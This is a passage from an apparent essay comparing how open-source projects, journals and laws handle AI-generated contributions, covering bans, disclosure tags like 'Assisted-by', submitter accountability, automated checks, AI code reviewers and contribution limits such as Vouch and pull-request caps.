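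Willison (2026) called Cro's argument the best he had seen for a blanket ban, because even a perfect generated pull request doesn't help Zig gain a new contributor it can trust. The argument holds only if people who use AI are less likely to become such contributors. Cro's evidence for this is Zig's experience with patches that wouldn't compile and first submissions of 10,000 lines. Cro accepts that an AI user could be a good contributor, but sees no reason to bet on one while plenty of other people want to help. That reasoning doesn't apply to a project with few volunteers.

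Cro also thinks critics who call the ban unverifiable have missed its point. Maintainers are choosing whom to work with over months or years, and someone who doesn't understand their own code will probably reveal that in conversation. But if maintainers can tell this from conversation, a project could require contributors to understand their code and let them choose their own tools.

Bans may also deprive a project of useful work. The developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, modified their own copy of Zig so that Bun compiled four times faster. Because of Zig's AI ban, they didn't plan to offer the change to the project. Willison added a reply from a Zig developer, who said the project would have declined the patch anyway because it had implications for the language's design.

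### People who rely on AI to write

Zig's rule against AI translation and spelling correction could exclude people who struggle with English. Zig lets them post in their own language, and readers can choose their own translation tools. According to a draft rule that zyxhere (2025) quoted in a discussion about musl, a library of basic C functions, maintainers would find it much easier to understand a foreign language than to untangle things a tool had made up. Posting in another language works for conversation, but it doesn't help someone write documentation in English. Michael Tsirkin, a QEMU developer, welcomed the proposal to allow AI in documentation because it helps non-native speakers so much.

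Bans on AI can also exclude disabled contributors. Ubuntu's server documentation team describes AI as an accessibility tool that lets many people take part in ways they couldn't before. Servo's ban covers "other probabilistic tools", which, read literally, might include speech recognition. Azabani, who has trouble hearing, favours allowing dictation because the speaker still controls the words, and says the policy had unintended consequences. AFNix's *AI Usage Policy*, which otherwise forbids generated content, exempts screen readers and speech-to-text software on similar grounds. These exemptions help people who can't type, but not those who need a model to draft the text for them.

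### Accurate reports of security flaws

A ban is especially hard to defend if the generated material warns of a real danger. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) responds to people who want curl to ignore vulnerability reports made with AI. He writes that these reports are now typically accurate, and that some describe flaws attackers could exploit. A flaw is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI model found it, so ignoring the report would leave curl's users exposed, which Stenberg calls a disservice to them, or even a betrayal.

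Open-source projects usually give no guarantees, so curl has no legal duty to fix its flaws. But the project has a reputation for security to protect, and some of its developers sell support that includes secure releases. It also couldn't rely only on reports from people who don't use AI, because all of the hundreds of reports it had received in the preceding few months involved AI to some extent.

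Someone who defends bans can accept all this and still refuse generated code. A vulnerability report describes a flaw in software that people already use, and maintainers can confirm the flaw and write the fix themselves. Rejecting a generated feature, by contrast, makes nobody less safe. NLnet Labs' *LLM Policy* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. It forbids generated code and documentation but accepts an AI-suggested fix inside a vulnerability report, because the suggestion can help locate the fault. SourceHut likewise lets people use an LLM privately for security analysis, provided that they write the code they submit.

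This reply is compatible with the copyright and mentoring arguments, since no generated code enters the project and a useful report doesn't have to come from a future maintainer. It does less to save reviewers' time. Stenberg says the reports are now hundreds of lines long and often repetitive, and that AI is still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, although many reports include a working demonstration of the problem.

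That reply doesn't work for stb or Zig, because their rules also exclude reports of bugs that people find with AI. Anyone who uses AI to find a serious flaw in either project has to leave the flaw unreported or not mention the AI, at least in the project's own channels.

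## The case for declaring AI use

If a project accepts AI-assisted work but requires people to declare it, they can report a flaw and be honest about how they found it. A declaration can also record where the work came from, keep people from mistaking a machine's words for a person's, and help a reviewer decide how closely to read. About half of the AI policies in popular open-source projects require a declaration, as do many journals, and EU and Chinese law require labels on some generated text. These rules differ on what people must declare and which uses are too minor to mention.

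### How a declaration helps a reviewer

Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for planning software that AI agents then build, encourages contributors to use AI, but its guide requires them to disclose any AI help and its extent, such as whether the AI wrote comments or code. Without disclosure, the guide says, it is "difficult to determine how much scrutiny to apply". One sample disclosure in the guide says that GitHub Copilot wrote most of the pull request. In another, the contributor asked ChatGPT to explain the existing code, then wrote the solution by hand. A reviewer should check the first pull request for code that nobody has understood, while in the second it is more likely that ChatGPT explained something wrongly.

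In July 2026, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued about whether to keep their rule on disclosing AI use. Jeff Layton proposed dropping it, partly because it wasn't clear why anyone wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, replied that he wanted to know how to review the patch and didn't care about statistics or the name of the model. Laurent Pinchart also used the information to decide which patches to read first, though he said any readable note would do.

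Reviewers can also give franker feedback when contributors declare AI use. *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating* (2026), by the company Mozilla.ai, points out that reviewers hesitate to suggest that a bot wrote someone's code, for fear of offending them. If the contributor has already declared it, the reviewer doesn't have to guess and can suggest better prompts.

All this depends on who declares AI use. In the kernel debate, one developer objected that inexperienced people who trust an LLM's output are the least likely to add the tag, because they are ashamed or want full credit. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 patches are generated and 10 of those have faults, while 3 of the 60 handwritten ones do. A maintainer has time to read 40 patches closely, and a close reading finds every fault. Reading 40 at random would catch about five of the faulty patches. If everyone declares AI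 use, the maintainer can read the 40 generated patches and catch ten.

Now suppose that only the more careful half of the AI users declare their use, and that their 20 patches contain two of the ten faults. A maintainer who reads those patches first and picks another 20 at random catches fewer than five faults, which is slightly worse than ignoring the declarations. Declarations can therefore direct scrutiny towards the more careful contributors when the less careful ones don't declare.

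A declaration is more useful if it also describes what the contributor checked. The template used by SPECTRE, a scientific software project, asks which tools the contributor used and for what, and has a box to tick for having read and understood the work. SPECTRE's *Policy about AI-assisted contributions* also promises never to hold disclosure against anyone. A good declaration for an imaginary patch might read:

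> Claude Code wrote the first version of the date parser and four of its six tests. I rewrote the time-zone handling, which was wrong for dates before 1970, and wrote the other two tests. I have read every line and can explain it. All six tests pass on Linux, but I haven't tried the code on Windows. I wrote this description myself and will answer review comments myself.

The reviewer now knows to test the patch on Windows and to look closely at old dates.

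### A record of where the code came from

The Linux kernel project asks for an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, which stays attached to a change in the project's history. The line's original format named the AI tool and the model version, followed by any specialised analysis programs. AI agents may not add the older, legally binding "Signed-off-by" line, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot*. The commit message therefore records the AI tool separately from the person responsible for the code.

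If a model is found years later to have copied somebody's code, or to make a particular mistake repeatedly, maintainers could use such a record to find the changes it helped to write. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) calls disclosure "trust infrastructure" for similar reasons, and lists licensing among the things disclosure protects. Recording which tools were used isn't new. When Gilbert (2025) proposed a disclosure tag for the kernel, another developer, Kees Cook, pointed out that the kernel's guidelines already asked researchers to describe the analysis programs and other tools behind their patches.

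Developers disagreed more about naming the model. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), who helps manage the kernel's documentation, circulated a change by Christian Brauner that shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that the names gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Chehab (2026), added that some developers use unreleased products whose names they may not be able to publish. The kernel project no longer requires model names, which makes it harder to trace the work of a faulty model.

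What the LLM did matters more to reviewers than its name. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, had already instructed his agent to list its tasks after the tag, such as design, code generation and tests. Brauner (2026) quotes a suggestion to grade the tag, from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Another participant wanted the information to accompany the patch but stay out of the permanent history. That would satisfy a reviewer, who needs it only until the patch is merged, but it would make later searches much harder.

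### What 281 AI policies require

Hora and colleagues' study of 281 policies is the broadest survey of these rules. They ranked GitHub projects by stars, a rough measure of popularity, and excluded copies of other projects and any with no activity in 2026. They then searched the top projects' AI policy files, general contributor guides and instruction files for AI agents, and read the matches to remove irrelevant ones. Another 36 policies came from well-known projects and organisations.

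The three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified each on six points, including whether it allowed generated code and whether it required disclosure. To check their consistency, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the 180 judgements. This agreement is reassuring, although they didn't adjust the figure for agreement by chance.

They found that 83.3% of the policies permit or encourage AI in code. Disclosure is required in 48.8%, explicitly optional in 4.6% and not addressed in the remaining 46.6%. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 51% required disclosure. It counted the software framework Electron among them, although Electron only "encourages" disclosure, so these figures may not always separate requests from requirements.

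Some projects have a reasonable argument for not asking contributors to disclose AI use. ClickHouse, a database, treats AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard. The maintainers of goose, an AI agent, would find it odd if a contributor hadn't used AI. Once nearly everybody uses AI, reviewers learn almost nothing from a contributor simply saying that they did, but it would still help to know how they used it and what they checked.

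In the policies Hora and colleagues studied, the pull request description is the most common place specified for declaring AI use, accounting for 68 of the 105 places they counted. Commit messages account for another 28. The required content varies more. Of 122 content requirements, 46% were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 33% for the agent's name, 13% for the extent of its use, and 7% for the model version.

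Some of these rules contradict each other:

| Project | Rule on declaring AI use |
|---|---|
| RustPython | Add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent and model. Don't use "Co-authored-by". |
| Apache Kafka | Add "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or a similar line. |
| FreeCAD | Describe the AI use in the pull request and add a line to the commit message. |
| Kubernetes | Declare it in the pull request description. Don't add any such line to commits. |
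| Requests | Remove any line that credits an LLM as co-author. |

Some AI agents add a "Co-authored-by" line automatically. A contributor who leaves it in will comply with Kafka's rules but break those of RustPython, Kubernetes and Requests, perhaps without knowing it.

The projects want different things from a declaration, so they have little reason to agree on a format. Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, gave its reasons in April 2026. Kat Cosgrove (2026), writing for its steering committee, explained that an AI can't be a co-author because it can't sign the legal agreement that the project requires of every author. The committee also feared that companies would cite an "Assisted-by" line as proof that Kubernetes endorsed their product, and had already seen this begin. Brendan Burns, a contributor at Microsoft, asked why the project accepted automatic updates from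 a program called Dependabot but not pull requests from Copilot. Benjamin Elder guessed that the reason was that Dependabot's updates are purely mechanical and involve no creative work that anyone could own.

Even so, a clear local rule can save time. According to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026), many pull requests had turned into arguments about AI before the project wrote its policy.

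The threshold for declaring AI use is often vague. Many policies apply only to "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" use. Spec Kit exempts small spelling and spacing corrections. Godot, a game engine, presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. That rule is easy to apply but a poor guide to risk, since one wrong line can create a security flaw. Kornia, a computer vision library, asks contributors to choose among human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Its maintainers admit that the last two overlap and won't punish anyone for picking the wrong one.

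These rules are also very new. Hora and colleagues separately tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files from the 10,000 most popular projects. Only eight dated from 2025, and maintainers had already revised 51% of the 92 at least once. Only 31 of the 196 recorded edits had a clear explanation, and seven of those 31 concerned disclosure. Projects may still settle on a common practice, as they did for codes of conduct, but contributors can't yet assume that one project's rule will apply in another, or in the same project a few months later.

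### Why unmarked chatbot replies seem rude

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, called disclosure "a common courtesy", according to freetonik's *GitHub Discussion on Requiring AI Tool Disclosure for Code Contributions*. Spec Kit's guide gives much the same reason, and puts rudeness to a pull request's readers ahead of the difficulty of reviewing it. This objection to undisclosed AI use would apply however good the code was.

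The case for declaring AI use is clearest in conversation. Someone who answers a question usually assumes that the other person wrote it, wants to understand the answer, and can say what they meant. A person who pastes in a chatbot's reply without saying so takes advantage of that assumption. Zig's reviewers found that the explanations they wrote then went to a model. Mozilla.ai's pull request template therefore asks contributors not to paste a reviewer's comments into an AI system and post its answer, but lets them use AI to think through a reply or correct its grammar.

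Many projects go beyond requiring disclosure. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies ban AI from comments and other communication, twice as many as expressly permit it. They also found that some of the projects with these bans welcome AI-generated code. Kubernetes closes pull requests if the contributor won't engage with reviewers directly.

The etiquette argument is weaker when the sender has done the thinking. Directus, which makes software for managing data, lets people use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write. A person who checks a translated reply and stands by it is still taking part in the conversation. But a short note about the translation would help the reader make sense of an odd phrase.

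### What journals and newspapers ask authors to declare

A declaration in a published paper informs readers as well as reviewers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that authors describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. It asks them to declare help with writing in the acknowledgements, and AI used for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. In its 2023 position statement on authorship and AI tools, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, also expects authors to state which tool they used and how. Neither body accepts a chatbot as an author, because chatbots can't take responsibility for the work.

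The publisher Springer Nature also asks authors to document their use of LLMs, but it exempts what it calls AI-assisted copy editing. The exemption covers changes to the grammar, spelling, style, tone and readability of text that a person wrote, including changes of wording. It doesn't cover "generative editorial work", in which the AI creates content.

The exemption is sensible, because readers would learn nothing from a declaration on every paper whose author used AI to correct punctuation. It also spares researchers who write in a second language from declaring help that a colleague might otherwise have given them. But editing can change content. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to make a sentence clearer, and it replaces "was associated with" with "led to". This turns an association into a causal claim. The author may regard it as a change of wording, which needs no declaration under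 Springer Nature's rule. Under ICMJE's recommendation, the author would declare the same help in the acknowledgements.

Small edits also accumulate. An author might accept new phrases and reordered paragraphs one at a time until the chatbot has written most of the text, without ever feeling that they had handed over the writing. Rules that exempt a type of task can't easily account for this, and an author who doesn't remember which phrases were theirs can't easily declare it.

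Newspapers leave more to their editors' judgement. In principles published in 2024, *The New York Times* promised to tell readers how it creates its work and, where it makes substantial use of generative AI, to explain how human oversight limits the risks. The word "substantial" raises the same difficulty as in software policies. A reader may care a great deal about a generated headline that an editor considers minor.

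### Labels required by law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these declarations compulsory. Organisations, and individuals acting professionally, must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

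The duty covers fewer cases than people might expect. An AI-generated article about an election needs a label if a website publishes it automatically, but not if an editor checks it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. Someone who pastes a chatbot's advice about a boiler into a forum in their spare time doesn't have to label it, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use from these duties.

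In effect, the EU accepts review as a substitute for disclosure. This makes sense if readers mainly need protection from text that nobody has checked, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know who wrote the article. The Act also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so an editor who skims 50 generated articles in a morning might claim the exemption. A voluntary code of practice is supposed to supply more detail. Its first draft, from December 2025, would have had publishers who rely on the exemption record the review and the person responsible.

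Article 50 separately requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. The requirement exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, so lawmakers have had to make much the same distinction as Springer Nature. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to add these marks if their systems were already on the market, but it did not propose giving publishers more time to label their text.

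China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more people and have no general exemption for text that an editor has reviewed. They combine visible labels with hidden ones in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside its content. People who post generated material online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Platforms must also check for hidden labels. They mark a post as generated if they find one, as possibly generated if they find none but the user declared it, and as suspected of being generated if they have neither but detect other signs of AI. A post can therefore be labelled even if its author declared nothing and perhaps used no AI.

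Under China's rules, an AI service may supply text without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. Hidden labels are less dependable for text than for images, because copying a paragraph out of a file leaves the metadata behind. China's system still relies largely on people to label the AI text they paste into ordinary forum posts.

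## The case for holding the submitter responsible and checking the work itself

Rules on declaring AI use work only if people declare it honestly. A project can avoid that weakness by applying the same requirements to every submission, whether or not AI was used. The submitter must understand the work, answer questions about it and take responsibility for any errors, and the work must pass tests that anyone can run.

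The contributor guide for Cypress, a tool for testing websites, comes close to this approach. It doesn't restrict AI use or require contributors to disclose it. Contributors must be able to explain how a change works and why it is correct. They must also check generated code for mistakes and needless complexity, and keep the change small enough to review.

### What submitters answer for

An update that deletes a user's files does the same harm whether a person or an AI wrote it. A rule that contributors must understand and test what they submit covers careless code from either source, and maintainers can enforce it without guessing which tool somebody used. Contributors can test a reviewer's claim that a function fails on an empty list, but they have no way to test a claim that a patch looks generated. The rule also won't go out of date as AI models improve, since better code will pass more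 often.

LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, has a policy that lets contributors use any tools they like but requires them to read and review all generated code or text before asking anyone else to. The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable. These rules also cover design proposals, security reports and review comments. The policy calls a submission "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, if reviewing it takes more from the project than the submission gives back. A maintainer can respond to an extractive submission with a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it, and the contributor can then make it smaller, simpler or more useful.

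Few projects treat the tool as completely irrelevant. LLVM asks contributors to label work that contains substantial generated content, to help reviewers. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, expects contributors to be able to explain every line, but Hora and Robbes also quote its request that contributors disclose when AI generated a significant portion. Icechunk, which stores scientific data, applies its policy no matter how someone wrote the code. For example, contributors may not describe their work by saying "This is what Claude came up with", but they may say that an agent wrote a first draft that they then reviewed thoroughly and understand.

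Hora and colleagues' survey of 281 AI policies found that 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or being able to explain the work. Only nine explicitly accept less. One of these, for the browser extension Gemini Voyager, tells contributors that they needn't understand every generated line. The survey also found that 43.4% of the policies, many of which also require high human involvement, make the contributor accountable. The rest don't mention accountability, perhaps because their maintainers think it obvious.

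### What a signature certifies

Open-source projects had a way to attach a person's name to a change long before AI could write code. In the early 2000s, the company SCO Group claimed that Linux contained its code without permission. The kernel's maintainers responded with the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that contributors accept by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, many other projects now use the certificate, including nearly all those the foundation hosts.

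People who sign certify one of three things:

- They created at least part of the work and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- They based it on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, allows this.
- They are passing on, unchanged, something that another person has already certified.

Signers also agree that the record of their contribution will stay public indefinitely. The certificate records who vouched for the right to use the code. It is not a contract or a licence, and it doesn't require the signer to have understood or even read the code. Someone forwarding a colleague's certified patch can therefore sign truthfully without opening it.

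The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from signing code submissions and requires the human submitter to review all generated code and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces these rules to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable. Sasha Levin, who offered to write down the rules, didn't commit to enforcing them.

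### What reviewers say they look for

If the tool didn't matter, reviewers would treat generated and handwritten changes alike. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries whether they do. They recruited developers who had reviewed code in projects known to receive pull requests from AI agents, developers from 182 other established projects, and people who saw the survey on LinkedIn. Each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers about both. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI.

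| What respondents reported | Written by a person | Written mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Size of the change affects their trust | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
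| Would stop reviewing over missing or weak tests | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| Would stop over complex logic they couldn't confidently follow | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| Would stop because nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Almost 65% of respondents initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more. The technical reasons for stopping a review were nearly the same for both, which suggests that reviewers don't need separate technical rules for generated code.

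The survey also supports holding a person responsible. For AI-written changes, 57.5% of respondents based their initial trust partly on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32.3% on the tool's reputation. Respondents were also twice as likely to want a statement that the submitter could explain and maintain the change when it was AI-written as when it was handwritten. Their interest in a named maintainer stayed about the same, at 13% or 14%, so a name alone apparently wouldn't give them the added assurance they wanted.

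Other answers count against ignoring the tool. Fewer respondents would approve AI-written work on the strength of its tests, and 35.6% wanted to know which parts AI had generated, compared with 11.7% for changes by people. (The second group might have used some AI too.)

These are self-reports. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the faulty revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers may therefore be both less prejudiced against AI and less thorough than they say.

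### Checks that don't depend on the author

Maintainers can test whether a program builds regardless of who wrote it. Docusaurus runs automated builds and tests on every pull request. In its guide, the project asks contributors for the exact commands they ran and the output, and for bug reports with steps that let the reader reproduce the problem with minimal effort. Raskin and colleagues found failed builds among the reasons maintainers gave for rejecting pull requests as slop, although most gave no reason.

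The Linux kernel has a stricter procedure for bugs that people find with AI. For anything beyond a trivial bug, the AI assistant should try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. If the bug isn't real, the work stops. Otherwise the assistant writes a fix, builds it, and confirms that it works by rerunning the reproducer or repeating the analysis. The report must state plainly what the assistant couldn't build, test or reproduce. A person then reviews the report and decides whether to send it. Maintainers can repeat most of these steps without knowing anything about the sender, and they can look first at whatever the report says wasn't done.

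Writing offers fewer checks of this kind. Software can detect an invented reference by checking whether the cited paper exists, but confirming that the paper supports the sentence citing it is much harder. If authors share their data and code, others can rerun the analysis, though this won't reveal whether the authors collected the data honestly.

Machine-checked proofs give the strongest assurance. LLVM's policy gives the good example of a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler can replace one piece of code with another without changing what the program does. Such a proof covers every input within its stated conditions, while tests cover only the inputs tried. The reviewer still has to trust the checking program and make sure that the proof addresses the right claim, but doesn't have to rely on the submitter's honesty or skill to know whether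 that claim is true.

Ordinary tests are weaker, especially if the same AI model wrote both the code and the tests. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, then tests it on 2023 and 2024 under the same assumption. Both tests pass, but the function wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. Someone who wrote a test from the actual calendar rules would have caught the mistake.

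This may explain why survey respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written changes (65.0%, against 52.1% for changes by people), yet less likely to treat those tests as a reason to approve the change. Rahman and colleagues point out that a generated test can repeat a mistaken assumption in the patch, though their survey doesn't establish that generated tests are less reliable in general. A project gets better evidence from tests that somebody other than the submitter wrote.

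### What a passing test leaves open

A patch can pass every test and still be a bad addition. It might duplicate an existing function or use an approach that the maintainers already rejected for reasons nobody wrote down. Of the 158 survey respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and 27.2% mentioned needless complexity, duplication or difficult upkeep. Asking what made approval harder encourages complaints, so these figures are better evidence of which problems reviewers notice than of how common the problems are.

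Tests also cannot establish that a feature is worth having, or that anyone will repair it in three years. A proof checker will accept a true theorem that nobody needs, and a paper with real references and reproducible results can still contribute nothing useful. LLVM's standard, that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review, requires this kind of judgement. Its policy acknowledges that nobody can weigh these factors objectively and leaves the decision to the maintainers. Icechunk moves some of the judgement earlier by asking contributors to discuss large AI-assisted changes before submitting them, when a bad idea can still be abandoned with little wasted effort.

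Verification may also leave reviewers less time for this judgement. When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they took, running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes, while writing feedback and assessing the design ranked lower. The rankings can't show whether reviewers spent less time on design. If they did, projects could end up with working code that is harder to maintain.

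### AI reviewers as a first filter

AI tools can also review code, which could save maintainers some of the first reading. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, tested how well this worked on 3,109 pull requests in projects that receive AI-generated code. Among pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people.

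They then examined 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging after a review by AI alone. They counted a comment as useful if it raised an important issue, such as a crash, a security hole or a maintenance problem. On 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful. For 12 of the 13 tools, the average share of useful comments was below 60%.

The gap in merge rates doesn't prove that AI reviewers did harm. A pull request may get only automated comments because no maintainer is interested in it, in which case it would probably have failed anyway. The study also didn't analyse the comments on pull requests that projects merged, so it can't show that noisy comments led to rejection. And the tools it examined are older than today's, which may well be better.

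Chowdhury and colleagues recommend giving AI reviewers narrow jobs, such as checking for security flaws or style violations, and requiring a person's approval before any merge. That seems a reasonable way to use an imperfect filter, as long as it doesn't close pull requests by itself, since a false alarm would then reject a careful newcomer's work. LLVM forbids tools that publish review comments nobody has checked, but allows optional ones that keep a person involved. Contributors can also run an AI reviewer before submitting. They then have to sort the real faults from the false alarms, which is fair if they claim responsibility for the work.

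### Whether the signer has read the work

Signing is as easy for a careless person as for a careful one, so by Spence's reasoning a signature doesn't show which kind of person signed. A project that relies on a checkbox labelled "I have reviewed this code" has little protection from people who tick it without reviewing the code. *AI CONTRIBUTING*, the contribution policy of the developer-tools company Coder, holds contributors personally accountable for work written mainly by AI but also requires them to verify it manually.

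Defenders of accountability reply that reviewers can ask the author to explain the work. In McGugan's experience, people who send slop never follow up on comments, so one question might filter out many of them. Suppose a maintainer receives 20 pull requests that would each take half an hour to review. Asking each sender a question takes two minutes, or 40 minutes for all 20. If only four reply, reviewing their work takes another two hours, so the maintainer spends two hours and 40 minutes instead of ten hours.

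This saving disappears if all 20 senders have a chatbot answer for them, as some of Zig's contributors did. Explanations are as easy to generate as code, so reviewers learn more by asking for something they can check, such as what happened when the contributor ran the program on a very large file. typescript-eslint's *AI Contribution Policy* goes beyond explanation and asks people to use AI only for contributions they understand well enough to work on, and revise after feedback, without AI. This would exclude someone who can follow generated code but couldn't have written it.

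Honest contributors can also overestimate how well they understand the code they submit. Linebender, a group of graphics and user-interface projects, has found that this happens when an AI agent took much of the initiative. It therefore requires disclosure even from contributors who have double-checked everything, on the grounds that reading code is different from writing it. This directly challenges the idea that the tool doesn't matter, although it is based on the maintainers' experience and not on a controlled comparison.

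A contributor who only passes messages between the reviewer and a model adds very little. The *AI Policy* of Asterisk, a telephone software project, points out that reviewers with access to AI could generate the code more efficiently themselves. Taking responsibility helps a project when the contributor also tests the code, understands the problem or is willing to fix what breaks.

Holding submitters responsible is most effective at deterring people who want to keep contributing to a project. A regular contributor who vouches for code they never read risks a reputation that took years to build. McGugan describes senders who have submitted dozens or even hundreds of pull requests to other projects, and they lose almost nothing if any one of those projects holds them responsible.

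## The case for limiting who may submit

A project that limits who may submit decides in advance whose work to read, so it relies less on holding careless senders responsible afterwards. If anyone can generate a tidy patch and a fluent explanation of it, the sender's record may be the best remaining evidence of whether the work is worth reading.

### The sender's record as evidence

A contributor's track record is harder to generate than a patch because it depends on other people's decisions. Someone with a merged fix has passed at least one review, and maintainers can rely on that result again without extra work.

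In the invented example of a project that received 95 careful and 360 careless submissions, all of them polished, reading everything took 455 hours and saved only 380. Suppose that 19 of the careful submissions and 6 of the careless ones came from people whose work the project had merged before. Reading just those 25 would take 25 hours and save 76. The other 430 would still not be worth reading, because fewer than one in five are careful. Limiting submissions to past contributors therefore makes the maintainer much better off, but it leaves 76 careful submissions from strangers unread.

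Real records may be less reliable. In Galdin and Silbert's study, freelancers' past ratings were a poor guide to ability. A history of merged work in the same project is probably a better guide, because the same maintainers judged the same kind of work.

### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto tried weaker rules before limiting who may contribute. According to RedMonk, he required contributors to Ghostty to disclose AI use from August 2025, and in late January 2026 he restricted outsiders' AI-generated contributions to issues the project had already accepted. In February he released a tool that checks who is contributing. Hashimoto's *Vouch* describes this as "an explicit trust model", in which people the project trusts vouch for others, who may then contribute.

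The tool works from a text file with one username per line. An invented file might look like this:

```
first-time-fixer
github:regular-reviewer
-github:patch-sprayer Sent untested generated code
```

The first two people have an endorsement. The minus sign marks the third as denounced, and the rest of the line gives the reason.

A newcomer might start by opening an issue that describes the bug they want to fix. If a collaborator (someone with permission to change the project's code) replies "vouch", the software adds the newcomer to the file. Replying "denounce" adds them with a minus sign. When anyone opens a pull request, the software automatically checks the sender. Collaborators, approved bots and anyone with an endorsement pass. The project can have the software close everyone else's pull requests, or only those from denounced people. Hashimoto lets each project decide what someone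 must do to earn an endorsement.

Projects can also use each other's lists, so that an endorsement or denouncement in one counts in another. This could save good contributors from having to earn trust again in every project, but it spreads mistakes just as easily. If a maintainer wrongly denounces someone because their writing looked AI-generated, other projects may exclude that person without having seen the work.

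The lists are public, so others can reuse them in ways the people who vouched never intended. A programmer posting as rosslazer, in *Show HN*, described collecting them from across GitHub and calculating a score for each user, with more weight for endorsements from popular projects. The next step was to let projects approve contributors automatically from the score. Projects with different needs would then admit someone who had been endorsed for explaining a bug well, and people would have a reason to collect endorsements for their own sake.

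### GitHub's limits and curl's cap

GitHub has built simpler limits on who may submit into its site. In February 2026, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two options. A project can turn pull requests off, which also hides existing ones, or let only collaborators open them while everyone else can still read and comment. GitHub extended the collaborators-only option to issues at the end of June, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026).

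A third control limits how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once. Anyone at the limit must close one or have one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without letting them change the code directly, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit. Since 28 October, projects have also been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts have reached a chosen age or who have had a chosen number of pull requests merged there, according to Chiang's *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026).

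The cap makes contributors choose which work they most want read. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes a developer of AutoGPT, a tool for building AI agents, who was more willing to review pull requests after learning that the sender hadn't just opened five or ten bad ones. But GitHub chose these testimonials about its own feature and published no measurements of review time or quality with them.

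curl adopted a very low cap in October 2026. In January, Stenberg had said that pull requests weren't a problem, because nobody needed to look at one until it had passed about 200 automated tests. By 24 October, Stenberg was reporting a steep rise over the previous month in pull requests made partly with AI. Their quality varied, and many people sent long generated explanations instead of talking to the maintainers. curl therefore cut the number of pull requests any contributor could have open to two, whether or not they used AI. Stenberg wanted people to get each change right before sending more.

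A cap of two open pull requests per person hardly affects a newcomer with one fix. Someone whose agent has produced ten patches must wait to submit the other eight, and can use the comments on the first two to improve them. But the cap doesn't limit the total, so a thousand strangers could still have 2,000 pull requests open. GitHub acknowledges that it also doesn't stop people from sending one patch to each of several hundred projects.

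### Closing the door to outside code

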